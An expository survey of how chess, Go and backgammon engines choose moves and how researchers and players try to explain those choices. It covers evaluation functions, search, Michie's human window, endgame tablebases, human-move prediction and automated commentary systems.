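# Explaining the decisions of game-playing programs to people

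## What a game engine reports and what a player asks

A game engine is a program that chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or backgammon. The best engines have been stronger than any person for years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading Go players, in 2016. People now use engines mostly for study. A player loads a finished game, and for every position the engine gives the move it rates best and a number for how good the position is, but no reasons. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, outputs only evaluations and a best move, according to its developers' FAQ. Websites add labels such as "blunder" and "brilliant" afterwards.

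Research in this field tries to supply the reasons for a program's decisions. Björnsson (2024) surveys the work on chess and argues that programmers' long pursuit of playing strength led them to neglect explanation in terms people understand. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes an interview in which the former world champion Viswanathan Anand said that people can still disagree with an engine, "but we have lost the ability to explain why".

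### How an engine chooses a move

Nearly every engine for a board game has two parts. An evaluation function gives a single position a number for how good it is for one side. A search looks ahead through moves and replies, and applies the evaluation to the positions it reaches. Chess engines usually score in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 traditionally meant an advantage worth one pawn. In the examples below, positive scores favour White and negative scores favour Black.

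The basic search method is minimax. Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth +40 and +60 to White, and the replies to B lead to +300 and −50. Black would choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +40 and B is worth −50. White should therefore play A, even though B could lead to the highest score. A move by one player is called a ply, so this search is two plies deep. An engine searches to depth one, then two, then three, and so on until its time runs out. The sequence of best moves for both sides is called the principal variation, and engines print it next to the score.

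The tree is too large to search in full. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and players often have 30 or 40 later on. Stockfish's developers estimate that an engine that examined every move would get stuck at a depth of 8 or perhaps 10, even at millions of positions a second. One remedy is alpha-beta search, which skips parts of the tree without losing accuracy. Once the engine has scored A at +40, it can abandon B as soon as it finds the reply worth −50, because B can then be worth no more than −50 to White.

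Stockfish also cuts or shortens branches that look poor and searches others, such as checks, more deeply. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered about 1.5 moves per ply on average, and the developers admit that this selective search misses some short forced mates that a plain search would find at a lower depth. A person who asks why Stockfish rejected a move therefore can't tell from the usual output whether it found a refutation or dropped the move early on a rule of thumb.

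### Two kinds of evaluation, two kinds of search

Until 2020 Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people had written by hand. Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, gives it as a weighted sum,

f(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + … + w₁₃c₁₃(s),

where s is the position and each c is the position's score on one chess idea: material, mobility (roughly, how many safe squares the pieces can reach), king safety, passed pawns (pawns with no enemy pawn left to stop them), and nine others. Anyone who knows chess can read such a sum line by line.

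In August 2020, *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced an alternative to Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, a small neural network that starts from basic facts about the board and has learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. In one test of 60,000 fast games, the new version scored 63% of the points against the old one, a gap of 93 Elo. Elo is a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. Stockfish kept both evaluations until version 16.1 dropped the hand-written one in 2024. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, has a newer network and gains up to 44 Elo over its predecessor.

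*Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (Sobczyk, 2021), the note to a development version of Stockfish, shows what players lost when a network replaced the hand-written evaluation. It gives both evaluations of a complicated middlegame position in which Black is a pawn up. The hand-written evaluation lists thirteen terms. In their middlegame values, Black gets 0.73 of a pawn for material and 0.79 for a passed pawn, while White gets 0.83 for mobility and 0.37 for space. The result is −1.00, meaning Black is better by a pawn. The network's result is +1.54, meaning White is better by a pawn and a half. Its breakdown has only two entries, "material", worth 0.57 to Black, and "positional", worth 2.12 to White, so it doesn't show what makes White's position good. The network's evaluation is probably the more accurate one, since it plays better chess on average, but only the hand-written evaluation gives detailed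 reasons.

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, differs from Stockfish in its search as well. Its network takes a position s and returns two things, which Pálsson writes as (p, v) = f(s). The policy p gives a probability to each legal move, in effect a guess at which moves deserve attention. The value v estimates the result of the game. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then builds up a tree by running down it many times, at each position following the move a with the highest total of

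Q(s,a) + C(s) · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average value the search has found so far after that move, and P is the policy's probability for it. N(s) counts the visits to the position, N(s,a) counts the times the search has tried the move, and C sets how much the program explores. If C = 1 and the position has 100 visits, a move with probability 0.40 that the search has already tried 49 times gets a bonus of 0.08, while an untried move with probability 0.05 gets 0.50. The search will soon try the untried move unless the first move's average value is much higher. After enough runs, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

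By Pálsson's figures, AlphaZero evaluates about 20,000 positions per move and Stockfish about 20 million. They also differ in how their choices can be explained. Stockfish's score comes from the position at the end of one line of best play, so a person can at least look at that position. AlphaZero's choice comes from averages over thousands of lines, so no single line contains the reason for it.

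### What the number means

Lichess, a free chess website that runs Stockfish for its users, holds that centipawns are fine for building engines and poor for human comprehension. Losing 300 of them in a level position is a disaster, while losing 300 in a position that is already won hardly matters. So the site converts them into winning chances:

winning chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 · cp)),

where cp is the evaluation in centipawns. For +100 the exponent is −0.368, e^(−0.368) is about 0.69, and 1/1.69 is about 0.59, or 59%. A player who drops from 0 to −300 goes from 50% to 25%. A player who drops from +1000 to +700 goes from about 98% to 93%.

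The constant comes from games between players rated about 2300, the level of a very strong amateur or minor master. Both sides get 50% in a level position, so the formula must be dividing the draws between them. Since the end of 2022, Stockfish's developers have instead set +1.00 to mean a 50% chance of an outright win between two equal copies of Stockfish, and 0.00 to mean a nearly certain draw. So +1.00 means different things on the two scales, and neither is based on club players' games. The number also doesn't reflect how hard the right moves are to find, a limit that Lichess acknowledges.

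### One position, and four questions about it

Chess notation names a square by its column (a to h, from White's left) and its row (1 to 8, from White's side). N, B, R, Q and K stand for knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, and a move without a piece letter is a pawn move. An x marks a capture, and O-O means castling.

A table of evaluated positions on Hugging Face, a site where people share datasets, includes this one from an ordinary opening: `rn1qkb1r/pbpppp1p/1p3np1/8/3P4/5NP1/PPP1PPBP/RNBQ1RK1 b kq -`. Neither side has captured anything. White has castled and has a pawn on d4. Black, to move, has a knight on f6 and a bishop on b7, and has advanced the g-pawn one square, making room for the other bishop on g7. After searching about 84 million positions, to depth 27, the engine gave four moves. The winning chances in the table come from the Lichess formula.

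| Black's move | Evaluation | White's winning chance | Continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1…c5 | +25 | 52.3% | 2.dxc5 bxc5 3.Re1 d6 4.e4 Nbd7 5.e5 dxe5 6.Nxe5 |
| 1…Bg7 | +50 | 54.6% | 2.c4 e6 3.Bf4 O-O 4.Nc3 d5 5.cxd5 exd5 6.Rc1 |
| 1…e6 | +55 | 55.0% | 2.Bf4 Bg7 3.c4 O-O 4.Nc3 d5 5.cxd5 exd5 6.b4 |
| 1…c6 | +60 | 55.5% | 2.c4 Bg7 3.Nc3 d5 4.Qa4 O-O 5.Bf4 Nbd7 6.Ne5 |

The table shows that 1…c5 is best by about two percentage points, but not why. A coach who compared the lines might notice that in every line except this one, White soon plays a pawn to c4, next to the one on d4. The coach might then tell a pupil to attack the centre before White builds it up. This explanation is a sensible guess that nothing in the output confirms.

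A player might ask why Black shouldn't play 1…Bg7. It is the natural move, and the printed line shows no punishment for it, only a slightly better game for White. Small differences in evaluation can also mislead. The lines for 1…Bg7 and 1…e6 reach the same position after Black's fifth move, by different move orders. An exact search would give both lines the value of that position, so the 5-centipawn gap between them comes from the engine's approximations and is not evidence that either move is better.

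Players also ask this sort of question about much larger differences. In *help 608*, a discussion on Chess.com, someone whose knight had taken a rook in the corner found that the engine ranked a knight check higher, and asked why Stockfish would choose a free pawn over a free rook. Another player guessed that the queen would join the attack. The engine could have shown a line of moves, but the first player would still have had to work out which feature of that line was worth more than a rook.

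A player may ask what the plan is, but the principal variation is only a forecast of moves, and it can change between analyses. In a separate analysis of the same position, the engine again put 1…c5 first, at +37, but this time continued 2.Nc3 cxd4 3.Qxd4, which leads to a different game. Black's c-pawn and White's d-pawn leave the board in both continuations, which gives the coach's guess some support, but a person had to compare the lines to see this. Grandmasters also have to work out the reasons for an engine's moves. Sadler, who writes about engine chess, describes a game in which Stockfish moved its king to g8 and let a pawn go. He concedes that the question of what Black had in return is "not easy to answer", though Black did get an open column for a rook and perhaps a little time.

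A player may want to know what to look for next time. The engine's output doesn't help with this, because every item in it is specific to the current position. In Lichess' *Make sense of chess engine output with Move Highlighter*, a player who built a tool for reading engine lines gives an example of what he would have liked instead: "white can't stop the pawn from queening". That sentence is useful because a player can check for the same thing in a different game.

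### What makes something an explanation

"Black attacks the pawn on d4" describes the move 1…c5, "+25" evaluates it, and "White will take on c5 and Black will take back" predicts what comes next. An explanation gives a reason the move is better than an alternative, for example that after other moves White gets pawns to c4 and d4 unopposed. An explanation can use all three kinds of statement and still be false.

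Game engines give good reason to doubt the "symmetry thesis", which Pálsson discusses and some philosophers have accepted. On this thesis, an explanation and a prediction have the same logical structure and differ only in when someone gives them. A second copy of Stockfish, with the same settings and the same amount of search, will predict the first copy's moves almost perfectly, but a player who owns both copies understands those moves no better than a player who owns one.

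Pálsson also distinguishes "why" questions, which usually concern a single decision or a small group of them, from "how" questions about a program's general behaviour. The four questions above are mostly "why" questions, though the one about what to look for next time goes beyond a single decision.

People judge explanations by at least four standards, and a good deal of confusion in this field comes from running them together.

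- Accuracy: whether the claims an explanation makes about the position and its consequences are true.
- Behavioural faithfulness: whether it fits the moves the program chooses, here and in related positions.
- Process faithfulness: whether it reports what in fact produced the decision inside the program.
- Usefulness: a measured gain in what a person can do with it, such as playing better or predicting the program.

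An explanation of a move can be accurate about the position but wrong about the engine, as a position in a tutorial on Lichess shows. White can take a pawn on f4 immediately or play 1.Nd5 first. If Black then defends the pawn by advancing another to g5, White can sacrifice a knight for two pawns and a strong attack. If Black doesn't, White takes the pawn soon anyway. A person would call 1.Nd5 a trap, which is accurate about the position because Black really can go wrong. But it is a false account of Stockfish's process, since Stockfish has no code for setting traps and no model of a fallible opponent. It is also a poor guide to Stockfish's behaviour. Stockfish gives the two moves essentially the same evaluation, so anyone who expected it to prefer the trap would predict it wrongly. The explanation might still help a student win games, but only a test with students could settle that.

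Authors sometimes mean different things by "faithful". Cui and colleagues call a description of an engine's strategy faithful if a player who reads it can pick the engine's moves. They measure this by how well players do when given the description, which mixes behavioural faithfulness with usefulness and leaves accuracy aside. One of their own examples shows that a description can lead to the right move and still be inaccurate. A language model, a program that generates text, advised White to capture "the d-pawn" on d5 with the queen, which was the right move even though the piece on d5 was a knight.

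## Why strong play can be hard to understand

In the interview that Cui and colleagues quote, Anand also said that people have lost the ability to argue with an engine. A player would need a reason to argue against, and the engine's output doesn't include one. Sometimes this hardly matters, because the player can see why the move works after a few minutes at the board. The gap between engine strength and human understanding consists of the harder cases, in which a grandmaster can play through the whole line, accept that it wins, and still have no idea how to choose the next move in a similar position.

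Strong play can be hard to understand for at least three reasons. Engines calculate more than a person can, they can draw on more stored knowledge than a person can hold, and they may separate good positions from bad ones in ways that players have no words for.

### Calculation, memory and missing words

People can often understand what a program finds by calculation, even if they would take much longer to find it themselves. In Chess.com's *Vishy Anand Interview*, Anand recalls that four people working full time on his 1995 title match needed a week or two for some discoveries that a computer now makes in two seconds. His team could understand these discoveries because they made them themselves. Calculation becomes an obstacle when the reason for a move is the whole search tree, where thousands of replies each fail for a different small reason and no shorter statement covers them all.

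A program's stored knowledge makes its moves hard to understand even when it doesn't calculate. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves* (2022), Sadler estimates that Leela, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, plays like a strong International Master (the title below grandmaster) without looking ahead. All of that skill comes from numbers that the network learned in training. In this mode, Leela produces no search tree for a player to follow and gives no reason for its moves.

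Stockfish is closer to the opposite case. Sadler says that its search "squashes" any mistakes its small network makes. He thinks that anyone who wants engines to provide explanations should start from the evaluation, because the search is far too deep to explain. This is sensible advice for a teacher, but when the search leads to a different move than the evaluation favors, an account of the evaluation describes a number that didn't decide the move.

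People can also lack the words to explain their own play. Anand said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler that as a young player he often found the correct move but didn't really know why it was correct. Michie (1982) describes patterns in the ending of rook against knight that chess masters recognise easily but that are "effectively impossible to program". Nobody could define these patterns precisely enough for a computer. An engine that plays well without giving reasons is therefore somewhat like a grandmaster, except that the grandmaster shares most of a vocabulary with the person asking for an explanation.

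### The human window

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who used chess endings as test cases, put calculation and memory on a single scale in *The Creative Computer* (1984). A look-ahead program stores very little and works out each answer when asked, while a look-up program works out the answers beforehand and reads them from a table. For example, a schoolchild who finds square roots difficult could square every number that might come up, write down the results, and read the table backwards.

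Look-up and look-ahead programs can both be right every time, but neither can explain its choices well. The look-up program can only repeat its entry. The look-ahead program can print every step it took, but that may run to a hundred million positions, too many for anyone to read. Michie calls the first kind too shallow and the second too deep. The human window is his name for the narrow band between them, where a program needs about as much processing and memory as a person has. He argues that a program has to work inside this window if people are to understand it.

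A program's place on this scale is separate from its strength, so a weak program can be just as opaque as a strong one. But the most efficient design for a machine will usually fall outside the window, because machines and brains have such different limits. Michie accepted that programmers must therefore give up some performance to get a program people can follow. He also argued that a friendlier interface can't make a program understandable if its inner workings are alien, and that the program itself must hold its knowledge as concepts people already have. His argument seriously challenges much of the later research, which adds explanations to a strong engine without changing the engine.

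Danny Kopec, a chess master and computer scientist, wrote his doctoral thesis, *Human and Machine Representations of Knowledge*, under Michie, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Their 1983 report for the European Commission, *Mismatch between Machine Representations and Human Concepts*, applied the argument to industrial automation. Operators have to step in when an automatic system goes wrong, and they can't do so well without knowing what the system is doing. Michie's example of too much depth is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a flood of alarms, readings and printouts led the operators to make more mistakes.

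Even a program that needs little processing and memory can be hard to understand if its concepts don't match a person's. It could fit on one printed page and still sort positions by combinations of features that mean nothing to a chess player. On Michie's view, a program must be of human size to be understood, but it also needs human concepts, which are much harder to measure.

In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino analyse the trade-off between time and memory in chess endings. They are responding to the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. They argue that the equivalent of Searle's point holds for a test confined to a chess ending, and that the human window hints at what a program's representations would have to be like to match human thinking.

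### Perfect play without reasons

Endgame tablebases are a hard test for theories of explanation because their play is perfect. A tablebase covers every possible position with a given set of pieces, and the program that builds it works backwards from the checkmates. It labels a position a win in one if the player to move can deliver checkmate, and a loss if every legal move leads to a position the opponent wins. The program repeats these two steps from the newly labelled positions until it can label no more, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tables are now publicly available for endings of up to seven pieces (Haque, 2021).

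Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought an early endgame database to a conference in Toronto in 1977. It covered king and queen against king and rook, about four million positions. The side with the queen nearly always wins with best play, and masters had thought they could win with it against any opponent. Two International Masters at the conference tried to beat the database: Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and Lawrence Day, a Canadian champion. Michie reports that they repeatedly failed to win, although every position they faced was a win for them.

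Textbooks told the defender never to separate the king from the rook, because the king protects the rook from the queen, but Thompson's program separated them repeatedly. When Berliner and Day wanted to know the idea behind this, the only answer was that it was in the program's table.

The program always chose the move that delayed defeat the longest. Suppose that keeping the rook beside the king loses in 18 moves and moving it away loses in 20. The program moves it away. The textbook rule of keeping the rook beside the king is meant for a person who can't see 20 moves ahead and wants to avoid a mistake. A program playing from a tablebase doesn't make such mistakes, so it can use a defence that works only if every later move is exact. A strange tablebase move may therefore have no purpose beyond delaying defeat by two moves, and a commentator who attributes a plan to it may be making the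 plan up.

Thompson's table also shows that process faithfulness can do little to help people understand a program's play. The program chose each move by looking up the position in a table built by working backwards from the end of the game. That description is complete and true, but knowing it would not have helped Berliner and Day play any better. Michie makes the same point about a chemist with a giant table of answers, who would understand little more after learning exactly how an answer got there.

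People can still learn from such an opponent. The American champion Walter Browne bet Thompson that he could win the same ending within 50 moves, the limit the rules of chess allow without a capture or a pawn move. He failed from a position that perfect play wins in 31. After a few weeks of study he tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move. Learning from the table was slow. Browne had to find his own way of organising what he saw in it, and he still needed many more moves than perfect play requires.

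Michie later tested how far this kind of study could go, with the British endgame expert A. J. Roycroft as the subject and two bishops against a knight as the ending. For more than a century, theory had regarded one defensive set-up for the knight as a draw. Thompson's tables then proved that the bishops win in nearly all positions, though it can take 66 moves. Roycroft studied positions and best play from the table, tried to work out the principles, and then played the bishops against the table's perfect defence. He did not reliably master the ending. One expert and one ending can't establish a general limit, and more time or a different method might have helped. But Roycroft had expertise, motivation and access to every correct answer, which is more than most players have when they consult an engine.

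Some endings are harder for people to understand than others. A chess columnist in The Independent wrote that perfect play without pawns can "look like nothing on earth", because people rely on pawns to give a position its structure. Pawns move slowly and can't go back, so players can make plans around them. This suggests that the difficulty depends on more than the number of positions. An ending with many positions but a fixed pawn structure may be easier to explain than one with fewer positions in which every piece can move freely.

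### How well engines predict people

One way to measure the gap between engine and human play is to count how often an engine picks the move a person played. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that engines that beat the best grandmasters still have difficulty predicting the moves of ordinary players, who make up most chess players.

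The best-known attempt to do better is Maia, a family of neural networks that McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson presented in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia uses the same kind of network as Leela but was trained on people's games on Lichess, with a separate model for each rating level from 1100 to 1900. It picks a move without searching. In the paper's tests, Stockfish matched the human move between about 33% and 41% of the time, depending on its search depth and the players' level. Versions of Leela matched it more often, but still less than half the time. Maia matched it slightly more than half the time when the model was close to the player's rating. Later models trained on human games, including Maia-2 and Allie, both from 2024, have raised the figure only to around 55%.

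A shallower search makes Stockfish play worse, but not much more like a weak person. If people differed from engines only in having less time to calculate, cutting the depth should have closed much of the gap. People evidently also notice different things and make different mistakes.

The percentages are an imperfect measure of understanding. A player who misses a two-move combination will usually understand it as soon as someone shows it, and in quiet positions several moves may be about equally good, so a mismatch there means almost nothing. Even a perfect model of human players would not answer Michie's complaint if, like Maia, it returned moves and probabilities without reasons. Maia could still help a coach choose which engine moves need explaining, by showing which ones a player at a given level is unlikely to consider.

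### How experts supply the reasons

AlphaGo's most famous move was move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, when it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Professionals usually made that kind of move on the fourth line, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take too much territory underneath. The part of AlphaGo that had learned to predict human moves gave this one a probability of about one in ten thousand, but the search chose it anyway. Some commentators first took it for a mistake. Later they credited it with linking AlphaGo's positions across the board and building strength towards the centre. This explanation may well be accurate, but players worked it out after the game, and their agreement is not evidence that AlphaGo's network represents anything like it.

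AlphaZero surprised chess players with how it used the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. It often pushed this pawn up the side towards the enemy king, sometimes as far as the sixth row, and left it there for the rest of the game. Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan made this one of the themes of *Game Changer*, their book on the program, and they explain it in familiar terms. The pawn takes squares away from the king, which can decide the game much later, when other pieces join the attack or the king needs to escape. Players had long known about such pawns, but AlphaZero's play suggested that they were worth more than players had thought, and worth more time and material to get. Players already had the words to explain the idea and only needed to change how much they valued it, which is a much easier gap to close than the one Berliner and Day faced.

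Sadler's method for finding such reasons is laborious. He has engines play many games from a position, varies the conditions, and looks for what the good results have in common. He might find, for example, that White needs to exchange queens or rooks. This reduces a huge search to something a person can understand, but he is inferring the reason from the engines' behaviour, and the method depends on a grandmaster noticing the right pattern. DeepMind researchers have since tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero's network and teach them to grandmasters.

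Before a world championship match, a top player employs other grandmasters, called seconds, to prepare openings with engines. Sadler says their real skill is turning the output of an engine rated 3650 into something the player can remember and use at the board against a human opponent. The engine's best move may be the wrong recommendation if the player has to find ten more exact moves to justify it.

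Sadler also told The Gradient that Peter Heine Nielsen, a second to the then world champion Magnus Carlsen, had described how the team found an idea by reasoning from what AlphaZero tended to play to what else it might play. Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play the idea. The team did more than copy AlphaZero, because they had a theory of how it played that extended beyond the games they had seen. The story doesn't show whether the theory was correct, and the only way to check would have been to give AlphaZero the new position.

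### Learning from engines that don't explain

Michie thought that people's mental structures couldn't change, so the machines would have to. The history of games since then is a good reason to doubt his premise. Backgammon players were early to change. Haworth (1998) credits TD-Gammon, a neural network program that rivalled the human champions, with changing the theory of the game. Go professionals had learned that invading the corner early gave the opponent too strong a wall, but they began to do it regularly after AlphaGo did.

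*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), by Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and Griffiths, compared more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 with the choices of a modern Go program. The quality of the players' decisions improved significantly after programs became stronger than people. Professionals also played more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

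Part of the professionals' improvement could come from memory, so it doesn't establish that they understood the programs without an explanation. Even a move that no professional has played before may be one the player saw on a computer the night before. Choi, Kang, Kim and Kim studied 749,190 professional moves and found that the gains were largest early in the game. This fits both memorised openings and better judgement at the stage where calculation helps least. Looking at what players do once the opponent leaves the prepared line would better distinguish the two.

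Anand thinks players can now learn a new opening in hours, while the Soviet grandmaster Efim Geller reportedly needed about six months. But he told Lichess in an interview that a player who follows the engine in an unfamiliar opening is "60% of the way" and probably lacks many of the details and finesses. The percentage is a figure of speech, but it illustrates the difference between knowing what to play and knowing what to do when something changes.

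The Go players also had more to learn from than "no explanation" suggests. They could try any alternative on a modern program, see how the estimated chance of winning changed, and look at the expected continuation. Shin, Kim and Kim concluded in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that professionals improved when they could see this kind of analysis, not only the program's moves. A player who can request thousands of evaluations can test their own reasons for a move. Sadler does something close to this, and it was much harder for the people who played against Thompson's table in 1977.

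People can learn to play better moves from an opaque program, and some of them probably learn to judge positions they haven't seen before. They can do both without being able to say why a move is good, as Anand's account of his own youth shows. The best record of how people explain moves is the commentary on professional games. Kwak (2026), in *When AI Becomes Routine*, studied about 1,900 hours of Korean Go commentary on YouTube from 2016 to 2025. He counted the sentences in which commentators named an AI system or talked about its output, such as the estimated chance of winning, the lead in points or the recommended move. BadukTV, the only channel that covered the whole decade, had effectively no such sentences before AlphaGo's match with Lee.

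| BadukTV | Share of all sentences | Of these, only name the AI | Of these, only mention its output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2016 to 2017 | 0.38% | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| 2018 to 2020 | 1.35% | 40.9% | 55.5% |
| 2021 to 2025 | 2.63% | 50.1% | 46.3% |

When Go commentators use a program's numbers without mentioning where they come from, Kwak reads it as a sign that the programs have become part of Go. But the trend on BadukTV is uneven. Sentences that only name the AI fell sharply, then again outnumbered those that only mention its output. His case is stronger in the late period, when he adds a second broadcaster and the share of sentences that only mention the output rises to 61.5%, but that broadcaster wasn't in the sample at the start. He also acknowledges that commentators may simply be following a broadcasting habit of not describing what viewers can already see. In a sample of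 broadcasts from the last period, a graph of the winning chances was on screen about 98% of the time.

Commentators vary in how much they explain a program's recommendations. Some pass one on with a phrase like "It says to block on this side now", which adds nothing to the program's output. Others interpret the output. One explained that Black's chances were rising even though the gap in points was shrinking, which a beginner could easily have taken to mean the opposite. Others note the difficulty of a move, as when a commentator gave the AI's answer and added that "honestly it is hard for a human to find". On some channels run by professional players, the program's suggestions appear on the board, and the commentator points at one and says "This side looks good", so a viewer can't tell whether the judgement is the professional's or the program's.

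## Explanations built from the program's own evaluation and search

The Korean commentators had to find their own reasons because the Go programs gave them only moves and numbers. Explaining a move is easier when a program calculates its score by adding up features that people recognise. A second program can then list the features that raised or lowered the score and turn them into sentences. These explanations should be faithful if the sum alone decided the move, since they come from that same sum. In most game programs, however, search also plays a large part in the decision.

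### Comparing two moves in backgammon

Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG, beat the new world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1 in an exhibition match in July 1979. A short match with dice is weak evidence about who plays better, but BKG is a good program for studying explanation because it relied on evaluation rather than deep search. Berliner points out in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that two dice can give 21 different rolls and a player can usually play each roll in about 20 ways, so every ply of look-ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. He chose backgammon because evaluation alone could decide the move. In chess, a search sometimes finds a good move for reasons that are not part of the evaluation.

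BKG's evaluation has the form

V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + … + AₙFₙ.

Each F measures something about the position, such as how hard it is for the opponent to get past a blockade. Each A is an "application coefficient", a weight that changes slowly as the game goes on. Berliner gives the example of chess, where a king should hide in a corner in the middlegame and come to the centre in the endgame, so a fixed weight can't suit both. Switching suddenly from one set of weights to another can also cause errors. In his example, one more exchange of pieces would turn a middlegame that looks good for White into an endgame that looks bad, so the program moves its rook away to avoid the exchange and makes its position worse. Berliner avoided such errors by making every quantity change smoothly. On the problems in an instruction book, the smooth version of BKG scored 66%, against 45% for the older version.

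*The QBKG System* (Berliner and Ackley, 1982) describes a program that uses this kind of evaluation to produce critical analyses of possible moves. QBKG arranges its features in a hierarchy, with broad ideas above more detailed ones. To explain why one move is better than another, it finds where their scores differ and selects which differences to mention.

In backgammon, a player can't land on a point that holds two or more enemy pieces, so a row of such points forms a blockade. A piece alone on a point is exposed, because the opponent can hit it and send it back to the start.

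| Idea | Weight | Move A | Move B | Weighted difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blockade | 0.8 | 50 | 20 | +24 |
| Safety of single pieces | 0.5 | 30 | 46 | −8 |
| Race to the finish | 0.2 | 40 | 45 | −1 |

Move A is better by 15 points. The program leaves out the difference in the race because it is too small to mention. It could then go down a level and find that most of A's 24-point advantage in the blockade comes from one extra blocked point on the board. The explanation would be that A is better because it makes the blockade much harder to pass, although it leaves a piece more exposed.

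Slowly changing weights help here too. Two moves from the same position get almost the same weights, so nearly all the difference in score comes from the features. If the weights changed abruptly, the program would have to explain why safety mattered more after one move than after the other.

The program still needs cut-off points to decide when a difference becomes "much", so two nearly identical positions can get different comments. This doesn't harm the program's play, since the cut-offs affect only what it prints. For BKG's choice of move, a comparison of this kind is about as close to process faithfulness as a short explanation can get. Its main fault is that it leaves out the smaller differences, but a reader could always ask for them.

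### When a move deserves praise

Michie was probably the first to propose research on automatic chess commentary, around 1980. In his theory of evaluative comments (1981), he examined when a move deserves a comment like "good" or "blunder" if the opponent can make mistakes.

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and a move can only keep that result or make it worse. This is enough to identify a blunder, but it gives no reason to prefer one drawing move to another.

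Suppose a position is drawn and White has three moves. After the first, nearly every reply holds the draw, and Black chooses a losing reply 5% of the time. After the second, only one reply holds the draw, and Black misses it 70% of the time. The third move loses to one very difficult reply, which Black finds 10% of the time, and wins against any other. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, White's expected scores are 0.525, 0.85 and 0.90.

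A commentator would probably call the second move good, since it sets Black a hard problem at no risk. The third has the highest expected score but gives up a draw, so it could reasonably be called either a "blunder" or a "brilliant gamble". To comment sensibly, a commentator needs to know both the result under perfect play and the expected result against this opponent.

The second of these numbers depends on who is playing. A move that is hard for a beginner to answer may be easy for a master. An ordinary engine's sum of features does not include this information, which is why Stockfish gave the trap 1.Nd5 and the plain capture the same evaluation. A network like Maia, trained on the games of players at a given level, could supply the probabilities, but the comment would then combine two programs, only one of which chose the move.

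### The Ljubljana chess tutor

In the 1990s the journal of the computer chess association held a yearly competition for programs that comment on games. Two members of the jury predicted that, at the current rate of progress, useful annotation programs for players of every strength would exist by the end of the century. The last entrant, Fritz in 1998, was good at choosing which lines to show but explained only tactics. In *Automated Chess Tutor*, Sadikov, Možina and colleagues at the University of Ljubljana built a system to fill this gap, using Crafty, a free chess engine with a hand-written evaluation.

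The tutor starts with the move in question and uses Crafty to find the principal variation that follows it. It treats the position at the end of that line as the move's goal and subtracts the starting position's score on each feature from the final position's score. A feature that has improved is something the move achieves, and a feature that has got worse is something the player gives up for it. Both positions have to be quiet, because scores in the middle of a series of captures mean little.

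Their main example is from a 1994 game between Kasparov and Alexei Shirov. Shirov, playing Black, moved his knight to c5, which Crafty evaluated at +43 centipawns. Crafty rated the rook move 16…Ra7 better for Black, at −1. In the line after the rook move, both sides castle and Black trades a bishop for White's strong knight on d5. The features change as follows, in centipawns.

| Changes that favour White | | Changes that favour Black | |
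| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black loses the pair of bishops | 20 | Pieces' closeness to the enemy king | 51 |
| Black's back row | 12 | Pawn structure | 27 |
| Black's bishops and pawns on the same colour | 12 | White's knight outposts | 15 |
| Mobility of White's bishops | 12 | White's back row | 12 |
| Placing of White's bishops | 10 | White's centralised knights | 6 |
| Mobility of Black's bishops | 6 | | |

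These rows would read awkwardly if translated directly into English, so about 25 rules written by chess experts refine the translation. One rule cancels the two back-row changes, which are equal and opposite. Another combines the two knight rows into the comment that White no longer has a strong knight. The final comment lists better pawns, more active pieces and the removal of that knight as advantages for Black, and the lost bishop pair and White's improved bishop as disadvantages.

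A club player can use this comment, but it omits the largest number in the table, which is for closeness to the king. By the program's own arithmetic, the changes along the line favour Black by 39 centipawns in total. Without closeness to the king, they would favour White by 12, and removing any other single feature would still leave Black ahead.

The omission was deliberate. The experts' rule for an attack on the king required a larger change than this one, so it produced no comment. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, discusses the same position and explains that chess writers don't say that one side's pieces are "less approximated" to a king. Black's king may also have been in no danger. Guid prefers silence to a false comment, which is reasonable in a teacher. But a reader who sees only the refined comment will think that the pawns and the knight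 account for the engine's score.

The comments also change too little when the engine's evaluation changes. In Guid's later version, Crafty evaluated Shirov's move at 0 and the rook move at −11, so the rook move's advantage had shrunk from 44 centipawns to 11. The comment in favour of the rook move hardly changed, because the method compares the start of a line with its end, which gives little information about why the move is better than another one. QBKG compares two moves directly. Sadikov and colleagues planned something similar but described it as still highly experimental.

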